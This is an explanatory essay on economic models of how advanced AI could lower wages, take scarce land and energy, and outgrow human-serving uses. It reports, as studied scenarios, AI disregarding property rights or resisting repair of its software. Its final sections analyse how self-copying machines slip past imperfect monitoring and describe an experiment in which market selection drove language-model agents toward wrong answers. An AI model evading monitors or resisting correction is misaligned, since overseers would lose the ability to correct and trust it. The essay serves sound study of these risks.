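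High machine upkeep could help people even if machines owned the land. Suppose maintaining a machine took 10 units instead of 1. People would then produce much more than machines per unit consumed, so machines maximizing their own number would keep some people as workers. This protection disappears if machine productivity keeps growing, as the proposition assumes.

New supplies of energy would help wage earners for a time. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, note that people use only a tiny fraction of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, and that AI might overcome one resource constraint after another. But if machines own everything, doubling the supply of land or energy eventually doubles the number of machines to 8 and leaves the human wage at 0.125. Wage earners benefit only while supply grows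 faster than the number of machines.

That leaves the possibility that machines will always need human labour. They need a great deal of it now, but US farms also needed horses until tractors replaced them, to use Korinek's example. If each machine needed a hundredth of a person's labour, and nothing could replace it, wages would have to be high enough to keep those workers alive. But with about 4 machines for each person who lived there before, the economy would need only about 4% of the original population.

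### Taxing the land

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz study a more conventional version of the problem, in which machines are property and do the same work as people. They show that a machine added to the economy earns its marginal product and also lowers existing workers' wages. The owners of the other inputs gain exactly what those workers lose.

As machine labour grows, wages fall if the other input is a fixed factor such as land, and the owners of the land eventually receive all the gains. If the other input is capital that firms can reproduce cheaply, workers need not be worse off in the long run. Capital then grows along with machine labour, and the wage can stay where it was while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wage forecasts from growth models vary a good deal with these assumptions, although Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*,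 consider a lower labour share a robust result of full automation.

Korinek and Stiglitz think taxes can solve this problem. Taxing a product discourages people from making it, but landowners can't respond to a tax by producing less land. The government can therefore take part of the rent and give it to workers without reducing output, leaving everybody at least as well off as before the machines came.

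In the numerical example, more productive machines lower wages but also lower the tax rate on rent needed to bring landless workers up to subsistence. Suppose the number of landless workers is fixed at 1 unit. When machines are 4 times as productive as people, the workers earn 0.25 and the rent is 1, so the tax must be 75%. When machines are 100 times as productive, the workers earn 0.01 but the rent is 25, so a tax of about 4% is enough.

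The tax would work equally well if machines owned the land, provided somebody could make them pay. A tax that gave people 56% of the rent would support as many of them as owning 56% of the land. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, distinguishes property rights from control over how resources are allocated in practice. He and Stiglitz acknowledge that their remedies assume that superintelligent AI will respect property rights. They suggest that if people and AI are fairly close in intelligence, people could still assert ownership by threatening to switch off the computers, but that if the gap is too large, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

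### Keeping some land for people

Korinek's September 2018 slides list three policies for the long run: a regular income that covers human subsistence, a "human reservation" of restricted property rights, and steering technological progress. The reservation addresses the model's central result most directly, because it aims to stop people from losing the scarce inputs.

Korinek and Stiglitz explain that people already own some of the inputs in limited supply. If the law prohibited them from transferring these to AI systems, they could go on using them however high the price rose. Energy is different because it is gone once used, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. A regular income could replace these rights, but it would have to keep pace with prices. If the prices of food and heating doubled, a fixed payment would buy only half as much.

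People's land would support many more of them if they could lease it out. If they keep half of it and farm it without machines, it supports 0.5 units of people. If they lease it to the highest bidder, the rent supports 0.93 units when machines are 4 times as productive, and about 19 when they are 100 times as productive. A ban on sales that allowed leases would give people most of the benefits of trade. But they would then depend on tenants far more capable than they are to pay the rent and eventually return the land, so they would be prudent to keep enough for their own use.

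Slowing or stopping AI would avoid the race. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this is feasible, partly because a graduate student working in a garage might create the first superhuman AI. The garage scenario seems less likely now that AI companies lease sites the size of Hawesville, and governments can find and inspect sites that large.

### Do people and machines grow this way?

People in rich countries don't keep having children until their incomes fall to subsistence. If the human population in the example stays at 1 and people own all the land, each person receives 1.25 when machines are 4 times as productive, and about 25 when they are 100 times as productive. In Korinek's model, this gain supports extra people instead. Because the frontier counts people without measuring how well they live, it greatly understates how attractive human ownership would be.

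The objection weakens the pessimistic result less. In his 2019 slides, Korinek includes a version in which population grows at its normal rate whenever income is above subsistence and more slowly, or not at all, when income is below it. Extra income then does not lead to extra people, but people with an income of 0.125 still cannot survive. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that any population decline would probably happen without mass starvation, because people would look at the price of space and education and decide they couldn't afford enough children to replace themselves. A falling population would then be poor evidence of hardship, since fertility can also fall when people are doing well.

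The growth function for machines is harder to defend, because Korinek assumes it instead of deriving it from their goals. Omohundro's argument gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, but not necessarily to spend them all on making more AI. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has to stop investing at some point and make them. By September 2018, Korinek had dropped the phrase about maximising growth and said only that his description of behaviour was equivalent to preferences.

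People may not benefit much even if machines have goals beyond their own upkeep and growth. If machines own the land and spend half their income on paperclips, each needs an income of 2 to maintain itself, so the land supports 1 machine instead of 4. The human wage rises from 0.125 to 0.25, which is still far too little to live on. Landless people could survive on their wages only if the machines spent at least seven eighths of their income on something other than their own upkeep and growth.

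Goals that can be fully satisfied are a more serious difficulty for the model, because machines that had enough would stop buying land. Korinek's proposition then depends on whether machines that keep expanding displace those that stop. Market competition might select for machines that keep expanding, a possibility that *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) examines.

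## Wages and the cost of living when AI bids for inputs

Machines can lower people's wages even when they are only capital, with no land or goals of their own. People who live by working depend on their real wage, meaning how much food, housing and heating an hour's pay will buy. AI can reduce the real wage by doing the same work for less and by raising the price of the land and energy used to produce those goods.

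### Ricardo's farm and the horses

The English economist David Ricardo described both effects in a chapter on machinery that he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He wrote the chapter to retract his earlier view that labour-saving machines benefited everyone once workers had found new jobs.

In David Ricardo's main example, an employer has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which he pays out as wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of necessities a year, enough to replace the £13,000 and give him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. The other half produce only £7,500 worth of necessities, and after he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 is left to pay workers the following year. The employer is no poorer, because he now owns a machine worth £7,500, but the fund for wages has shrunk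 by 58%.

Ricardo didn't think the loss had to be permanent. The machine makes goods cheaper, so the employer can save more of his profit and eventually hire people again. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because the capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

Another of his examples is closer to the competition between people and data centres. A farmer employs 100 men and finds that he would produce more by giving horses the food that now feeds 50 of the men. He makes the switch, and those 50 men lose their livelihoods unless the farmer's income rises enough for him to employ them as well as the horses.

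In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior accepted that machines could lower wages in this way, but only if they consumed more of the workers' goods than they produced. Ricardo's condition for machines not to harm workers is harder to meet. His horses increase the farm's output, but the men still go hungry if the farmer spends the increase on furniture. A data centre that used farmland and raised harvests elsewhere by more than it displaced would pass Senior's test, but whether it passed Ricardo's would depend on who could afford the extra food.

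The number of horses and mules on US farms rose throughout the age of steam, to roughly 26 million in the 1910s. For decades machines had made horses more useful, since railways needed carts to carry goods to and from stations. Tractors, cars and lorries then cut the number to about 3 million by 1960. The earlier rise gave no indication of what would happen once engines could do the horses' own work.

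The analogy between workers and horses is limited because horses couldn't own land or shares, vote, or learn a new occupation. People can do all of these, although most of them are ways to get an income other than wages. Horse numbers also fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, and the United States now has several million more horses than in 1960, mainly because people enjoy riding them.

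### Wages that follow the price of computers

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled an economy where machines first raise wages and later lower them. Output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour consists of people plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. Workers earn their marginal product, αY/L.

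While intelligent machines are too expensive to build, L is simply the number of people, so the wage rises with output per person. Ordinary computers raise it by helping the economy grow. Once an intelligent machine can earn back its cost, investors keep building them until there is no extra profit in it. From then on the wage is

w = (r + d)P,

where P is the price of a machine that does one person's work, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the price is falling. This is the rent an investor has to charge to cover interest and the machine's loss of value.

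If computer prices halve every two years, the annual rate of decline, d, is about 0.35. At an interest rate of 15%, a machine that costs 100,000 then rents for 50,000 a year. An equally good machine rents for 25,000 after two years and about 1,600 after ten. A person who does the same work has to accept the same pay.

Hanson calculates that, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers, output grows by 4.3% a year before intelligent machines arrive and by 45% a year afterwards. Over ten years at the faster rate, output rises about ninetyfold while the wage falls by 97%. The share of income earned from work therefore falls towards zero.

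The exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. A fixed input such as land, with an exponent of 0.23, would have the same effect. Hanson makes this assumption to keep growth from accelerating without limit, and it also makes wages fall faster. Wages would fall even without this assumption, because machine workers get cheaper much faster than the factories and roads they work with.

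The transition could also be quick. In a version of his model with many kinds of job, Hanson assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, if computer prices kept halving every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

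People whose wages collapse are not necessarily poor, because their incomes can still rise rapidly if they keep a constant share of the capital. Bryan Caplan's *What the Future Holds*, an account of a conversation with Hanson, describes a future in which wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans still consume far more than the subsistence level.

### A race between automation and investment

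In Hanson's model, wages fall because machines keep getting cheaper. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave out this price decline and examine whether there are enough machines to meet demand. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can.

They divide all work into small tasks, of which a fraction Φ can be automated. Capital can do only the automated tasks, while people can do any of them. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for less of another. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output from K units of capital and L units of labour is

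Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L),

as long as people work only on tasks that machines can't do. That holds until Φ reaches K/(K + L). Beyond this point there are too few such tasks to keep everyone busy, so people also do automated work and earn the same as a unit of capital. Output is then simply A(K + L), and the wage is A.

The table shows what this means for an economy with 9 units of capital, 1 unit of labour and A = 1.

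| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation raises wages at first, because it puts plentiful capital to use and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, wages start to fall because workers are crowded into too few tasks. Wages are back at their starting level when 90% of tasks are automated, so they can collapse well before machines can do everything.

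Investment can prevent this. If the economy had 36 units of capital instead of 9 when automation reached 90%, the wage would be about 9.5 instead of 1. But once every task is automated, the wage is 1 however much capital there is.

Korinek and Suh work out the outcome of this race when some tasks always need people. With their parameters, capital eventually grows by up to 18% a year. If the fraction of tasks that still need people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year, much as they have in the past. Faster automation raises wage growth until the fraction is shrinking by 9% a year, when wages grow by 18%. Beyond that, investment can't keep up. If the fraction shrinks by 15% a year, wages grow by only 6%, and if it shrinks by more than 18%, they fall to A and stay there.

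Labour keeps a constant share of income if automation is slower than 9% a year and loses its whole share if automation is faster than 18%. Between those rates, Korinek and Suh write that labour's share approaches one. This looks like a slip, because by their formulas wages then grow more slowly than output, so the share must approach zero.

In their simulations, if AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that machines can't do, and wages crash but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. The starting wage works out at about 1.4 and the wage after full automation is 0.5, so workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay.

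The outlook for wages is considerably worse if production also needs an input that nobody can produce, such as minerals. Korinek and Suh add such an input and give it 10% of income. Each extra machine then adds less to output, so investors stop adding machines when the return no longer justifies the cost. Automation continues, however, and eventually outpaces capital accumulation, even if some tasks always need people. In the scenario with 1% automation a year, wages rose forever without the fixed input. With it, they peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

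If AI speeds up research, by contrast, the technology level A rises, and wages rise with it even after labor is no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh expect this effect to be strong, but they think fixed factors will probably limit both production and research eventually. They do not model the two effects together.

### The wage as the price of saved compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, though not about labour's share of income. He assumes that AI will be able to do all valuable work given enough compute, meaning computing power and, where needed, the energy to run machines. He also assumes that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

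Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and live performance are probably supplementary, because the economy could grow forever with the same number of concerts. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

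Before that point, compute and human skill are like an oven and a cook, and more of one makes the other more valuable. Afterwards they simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A(Q + cH),

where Q is total compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from one unit of compute. (Restrepo allows c to differ between skills.) A worker adds Ac to output and earns exactly that, because hiring the worker frees c units of compute for something else.

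Suppose there are 100 workers, each producing as much as 10 units of compute, and each unit of compute produces 2 units of output (A = 2). The wage is then 20. With 1,000 units of compute, output is 4,000 and workers receive half of it. With 99,000 units, output is 200,000 and the wage is still 20, so workers receive 1%. As compute grows further, labour's share approaches zero while the wage stays the same.

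The cost of compute also limits wages in supplementary work. A musician can keep a job that AI never takes over, but only by earning less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the performance. Workers can keep their jobs through automation without sharing in growth, as Fortune (2026) notes in an article on Restrepo's findings.

The figures Restrepo cites suggest that people could be valuable for some time. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and, using a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at about 10^21, which is equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. In the very long run, he allows for computing power of 10^54 operations per second, which would make the capacity of all human brains combined negligible.

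Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AI. Workers could always move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. In an efficient economy they would move only if they earned less outside the zone, so total wages outside it must be at least as high as they were before AI.

In this argument, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would also have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy, but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. That is true of people as a group, but a tenant whose rent rose by more than their wage would still be worse off.

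### A job that doesn't pay for food

Some economists think trade will protect workers whatever AI can do. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 circuits or cook 10 meals, while a person can design 1 circuit or cook 1 meal. The machine gives up 10 circuits for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only 1. If they trade at 5 circuits a meal, the person gets 5 circuits for an hour's cooking instead of the 1 they could have designed, and the machine gives up 5 circuits for a meal instead of 10.

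Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this to a future in which AI is better than people at everything. He argues that compute will always be limited, so firms will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. The IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes his conclusion that it is possible, and perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain.

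In Restrepo's formula, a person can earn at most the value of the compute needed to replace their work. Suppose an hour of compute on an important problem is worth 1,000, and the same computers could do a person's hour of work in 36 seconds. Hiring the person saves a hundredth of an hour of compute, so they can earn at most 10 for that hour. If better software reduces the 36 seconds to 3.6, the limit falls to 1. Smith is right that people would still have work, but expensive compute supports wages only as long as AI needs a lot of it to replace someone.

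Restrepo adds that the two sides wouldn't fully specialise. When one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set the price. In the example, there would be so many machines that some would cook, and meals would sell for 10 circuits each. The person would receive the entire gain from trade. Even that may not be enough to live on, because the theory only compares trading with not trading and doesn't account for what food costs.

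Suppose it takes one hectare to feed a worker who earns 10 a year, and farmers rent that hectare for 6. A data-centre company then offers 50 a year to cover it with solar panels. Farmers must now pay 50 to keep the land, so the worker's food costs at least 50 a year. The worker still has the same job, and both worker and employer still gain from it, but the wage covers only a fifth of the rent, and even tripling it wouldn't be enough. A worker who owned the hectare could still afford food, because they would receive 50 in rent as well as 10 in wages.

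Smith accepts that his argument doesn't hold if people have to compete with AI for land to grow crops or electricity to run farm machinery. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that comparative advantage implies some human labour will remain valuable but implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, made a related argument in a 2024 essay. He wrote that comparative advantage shows that two countries gain by trading, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. When Europeans reached the Americas, they didn't necessarily value the inhabitants' labour more than the land. Yudkowsky is describing an AI that can take what it wants. A market involves a similar comparison between the value of a person's labour and the value of the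 land that supports them, except that the landowner gets paid.

### Wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) bases a wage forecast on the scarcity of land. He estimates that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He describes these figures as guesses informed by a model.

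In the model, output is

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c,

where W is land or some other input that nobody can produce, and the exponents add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. If labour grows and capital doesn't, wages fall quickly. With a labour exponent of 0.6, ten times as many workers means a wage 60% lower. Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking.

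If capital grows as fast as labour, only the fixed supply of land lowers wages. When both grow by a factor of n, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), where c is land's share of income, so the result depends heavily on that share. The table gives the wage as a percentage of its starting level, assuming no improvement in technology.

| Land's share of income | Labour and capital up 1,000 times | Up 1,000,000 times |
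|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 71% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 0.4% |

By this measure the danger seems remote. With a land share of 10%, a fourfold improvement in technology would offset a millionfold increase in machines. According to Korinek's NBER article, living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. With the same land share, labour and capital would have to grow about ten-trillionfold to undo that rise.

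The table measures wages against everything the economy produces, including goods such as software that people can't live on, however cheap they become. In the same model, wages do much worse when measured against land. The rent on a hectare is cY/W and the wage is aY/L, so a year's wage can rent (a/c)(W/L) hectares. If machines make labour a thousand times more plentiful, a wage rents a thousandth as much land, whether land's share is 5% or 40%. Better technology in general doesn't help, since A raises wages and rents in the same proportion, but technology or habits that reduce the land each person needs do.

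Barnett also explains why wages wouldn't stop falling at human subsistence. When only people work, a wage too low to live on reduces the population, which makes workers scarcer and pushes the wage back up. AI removes this floor. If a machine that does a person's job costs 2 a year to run and a person needs 10 to live on, firms profit from adding machines until the wage has fallen to 2.

Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while, possibly for many years after AGI, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very long run, but it gives little support to any particular forecast for this century, because Barnett thinks the limits are far away. The one-in-three chance within 20 years therefore depends mainly on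 AI workers multiplying faster than everything they need to work with.

### What could keep people fed

One reply is that AI will make most things cheaper. Suppose a household spends 40% of its budget on the land used for its food and housing, and 60% on things machines can make. If the machine-made things become 90% cheaper, the cost of land can rise to 2.35 times its old level before the household is worse off on the same wage. After that, further price cuts on machine-made things can't help much, because the household already spends very little on them.

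Energy is more promising than land, because new power stations can eventually meet the extra demand. But solar panels and power lines need space, so energy supply still depends partly on land.

People may not need much land, though. A person eats about 10 million joules of food a day, which is roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square metre in a day, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure. Crops capture only a small part of that energy, but a hectare is 10,000 square metres, so there is a lot of room for yields to rise. If better farming fed the worker in the earlier example from a tenth of a hectare, the rent would be 5 instead of 50, and a wage of 10 would cover it. The wage would fall short again if AI then found a use for the land that paid more than 100 a hectare. Whether wages stay above subsistence could therefore depend on food yields rising as fast as land rents.

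People could also live on income other than wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects investments, government support and charity to keep people comfortable. But he notes that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and would then have no adequate wage to fall back on. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the income it earns. In his model, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, so even a low tax rate would eventually raise more than all wages combined.

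Finally, customers might want a person to do the work. Hanson considers services that only people can provide, perhaps because being served by a real human carries status. If spending on these services stays at 5% of output, wages rise with the economy even after machines can do everything else. Growth is modestly slower, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. Korinek and Suh call such occupations "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples.

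Governments could also keep machines out of other kinds of work. Korinek and Suh calculate how fast automation should go if the only aim is to make wages grow as quickly as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the government wouldn't need to intervene until about year 14. If it holds automation back from then on, wages rise instead of collapsing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

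Restrepo is more doubtful that customers will keep preferring human workers. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist when a superhuman team of AI therapists was available at any hour, and whether parents would keep a sick child from the best treatment because a machine provided it. If customers will always accept an AI therapist that uses enough compute, the cost of that compute caps a human therapist's pay. Wages can rise as Hanson describes only if some customers would refuse an AI however much compute it used, and have enough income from other sources to pay for a person.

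## Competitive markets that favour self-copying machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, shows how competition could turn an economy away from serving people even if no machine owned land or wanted anything. In their model, people own every firm and all the electricity and can unplug any machine. The problem arises from software that puts slightly too much of a machine's output into making more machines.

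### Machines that make machines

Each firm runs one machine, made up of a unit of hardware and the software that controls it. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets. The software allocates the first h units of output to new machines and the rest to consumption goods. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the software. Production uses up the old machine, so each machine has to make one copy of itself to keep the number of machines constant. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots and, more loosely, AI that helps to train AI.

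Suppose that a unit of machines (which could be a million of them) makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output when given e units of electricity, and that the total supply of electricity is 1. One unit of machines then makes 2 units of output, of which one replaces the machines and people consume the other. Two units of machines share the same electricity and make about 2.67, which leaves 0.67 for people after replacement. Three units make exactly 3, so replacing them uses up everything. Consumption is highest with one unit of machines, where a small addition to the stock adds just enough output to replace itself.

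The paper assumes that each input's marginal product grows without limit as the quantity used approaches zero. In this example, the marginal product of electricity approaches only 4, and the results still hold.

If firms chose what their machines made, the market would reach the best outcome. A machine, a unit of consumption and the electricity would each cost 1, and the electricity's owners would spend their income of 1 on the unit of consumption. When software makes the choice, the outcome depends on what buyers know about it.

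### Buyers who can read the software

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1. Given one unit of electricity, each makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumption. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if a small number of such variants cannot spread. The ordinary machines replace themselves one for one, so a variant spreads if its numbers grow at all.

If buyers can identify the variant, it can have its own price. Suppose it sells for 0.9. A firm that buys one pays 0.9 for the machine and 1 for electricity, and earns 0.9 from consumption goods and 0.99 from the copies, so it loses 0.01. Firms would also lose money at any other price between 0 and 1, so nobody buys and the price falls to zero. A firm that already has a variant would then pay 1 for electricity to make 0.9 units of consumption goods and some worthless copies, so it leaves the machine unplugged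 and the variant dies out.

Theorem 1 guarantees that some efficient equilibria have this kind of stability when buyers can tell all machines apart, but not that all do. If the variant sold for exactly 1, firms would break even on it, give it electricity and let it spread. Transparency therefore makes it possible for the market to stop variants, but doesn't ensure that it will.

### Buyers who cannot tell machines apart

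When all machines look the same, they sell at the same price and receive the same electricity. The variant's numbers then grow by 10% a generation, or about 117-fold in 50 generations. By Theorem 2, the efficient equilibrium is unstable in this case, and the only stable equilibrium has three units of machines and no consumption.

The machines in that equilibrium put their first 4 units of output into copies. They can't produce 4 units with any amount of electricity, so they make only copies. Each gets a third of a unit of electricity and makes one copy. As in Korinek's economy without people, the machines use everything they produce, but here people still own all the electricity. Its price is zero because no machine turns it into anything people want.

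Adding a few well-designed machines would not help. An ordinary machine with h = 1 would also get a third of a unit of electricity, make one unit of output and put all of it into a copy, so it would neither spread nor die out. Machines that made only 0.9 copies each would leave something for people, but after 50 generations their number would fall to about half a per cent of what it was at the start.

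Ely and Szentes compare these two equilibria without following the economy from one to the other. They note in a footnote that letting firms discard machines for free complicates the analysis without changing it much. In the example, free disposal makes the decline gradual. Firms scrap the surplus copies and give each remaining machine more electricity, so consumption is (2 − √h)² when every machine is of type h.

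| Output each machine puts into copies first | Share of copies that firms scrap | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.07 |

At every stage, machines that make still more copies can spread, until consumption reaches zero at h = 4. But long before then, firms would be scrapping a third of the machines they made and people would be consuming 40% less, so someone would very likely investigate the software.

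### Why precise monitoring can fail

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies between these two. Buyers cannot predict what a machine will do, but they see an estimate of how many copies its parent made, which can be off by up to a in either direction.

Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. In equilibrium, buyers pay the same price for any machine with a reading in this range, because an ordinary machine could have produced it. Only a reading above 1 + a reveals that a parent made too many copies. The harshest thing buyers can do then is to scrap the whole batch, in which case the variant's numbers grow each generation by a factor of

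h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The second factor is the chance that a batch escapes detection.

Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. Buyers catch half the batches from a variant with h = 1.1. Its growth factor is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it soon disappears. A variant with h = 1.01 gives an impossible reading only when the error is in the top 0.01 of its range, which happens 0.5% of the time. Its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads.

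Equation 9 in the paper gives the general reason. It measures how the growth factor changes as h rises:

G(1 + a − h) − h·g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the error, meaning how likely errors near a given size are. At h = 1 the first term is 1 and the second is zero, so making slightly more copies always pays at first. Halving a small deviation halves its reproductive advantage but cuts the chance of detection to about a quarter in this example. Better monitoring catches smaller deviations, but a small enough one still gets through. Theorem 3 concludes that with anything short of perfect monitoring, the only stable equilibrium is the one without consumption.

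The second term is zero because the paper assumes that the error density is continuous, which makes errors near the limits vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5% of batches from the 1.01 variant, and it would die out because its growth factor would be about 0.96. More generally, a small deviation fails if each extra 1% of copies raises the chance of detection by more than one percentage point. Errors that fade smoothly are probably more realistic than errors with a sharp cut-off. Still, the theorem depends more on how buyers treat rare, extreme readings than on how accurate the typical reading is.

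A stricter rule would protect the efficient economy even with fading errors. An inspector who scrapped every batch with a reading above 1.09 would destroy 0.5% of the ordinary machines' batches and 2% of those from the 1.01 variant, more than cancelling the variant's 1% advantage. No other machine that makes extra copies would gain on the ordinary ones either. Individual buyers have no reason to apply such a rule, because nearly all the machines with high readings are good. A modest regulation seems able to fix the failure, at least in this example.

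Keeping records would also help. The price in the model depends on a single reading from a machine's parent, but buyers could average readings across the machine's whole line of descent. With a thousand readings, the average would normally be within about 0.003 of the true value, so an excess of 0.01 would be easy to detect.

### Copying, retraining and time

Machines in the model copy themselves, and their copies do the same, so an error passes down to all later generations. AI companies usually install copies of a master file, so an error in one copy goes no further. The model fits better where AI systems help design their successors. A flaw could then enter through training as well as copying. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites Ely and Szentes as showing how AI agents' mistakes could do more damage when the agents work in production as well as shop for people. It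 also likens misspecified rewards to incomplete contracts. Ely and Szentes's paper does not seem to have drawn a detailed published reply.

The model also assumes that firms don't repair the machines' software. If they reinstalled the original on a tenth of all machines each generation, the number of machines running the 1.1 variant would be multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each generation, and the variant would slowly die out. Firms would need a trustworthy original and some idea of what counts as a fault. Such repairs should be feasible if the machines have no goals and don't resist, but they would be much harder against an AI that wanted to keep its software.

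If buyers could audit the code, the transparent case would apply. Ely and Szentes assume that people cannot predict a machine's choices even when they have its code, which seems reasonable for today's large neural networks. But random checks on individual decisions might work in place of a perfect audit if the chance of catching a machine rose in proportion to how often it deviated, because a machine could no longer deviate slightly with almost no consequence.

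An unstable equilibrium can also last a long time. If one machine in a million is a 1.1 variant in a market where all machines look alike, the variant takes about 145 generations to become as common as the ordinary machines. With the noisy readings and harsh scrapping described above, the 1.01 variant takes about 2,800. Making the readings ten times as precise makes this about a hundred times longer, because only much smaller deviations then escape.

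How many years this takes depends on how long a generation lasts. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes roughly three months to a year. At that rate, 145 generations take 36 to 145 years, and 2,800 take at least 700. In the fastest case, a machine that put all its output into copies would double its numbers each generation. Without monitoring, it could go from one in a million to half of all machines in about 20 generations, or 5 to 20 years.

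### Selection without a plan

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether market selection could change the behaviour of real language models. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and had them solve the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. In one market, an agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for each token (a piece of text) it produced. The researchers replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose instructions were a rewritten version of a profitable agent's.

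Accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10% over ten runs, while the average amount of text roughly halved. Working through a problem takes text, so selecting for brevity also favoured wrong answers. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". In a second market, which fined agents for errors and charged nothing for text, accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, although that change was not statistically significant. The rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain the fall in the first market.

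No agent knew the payment rules or received feedback, so none could have planned this. The result supports the assumption that selection can work on software that has no desires. It also shows that selection can be fast when variation is large, since each run in the first market replaced only about 50 agents. But the customers kept paying for wrong answers, and most real customers would soon stop if they could check the answers. The second market resembles Ely and Szentes's transparent case because agents whose behaviour customers disliked lost money and disappeared.

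The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a broader version of this point in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They are replying to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which warns that competition will select for selfish AI. They argue that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose animals, and can select for docility even in a ruthless market, but they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Boudry returned to the subject in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI that can evolve.

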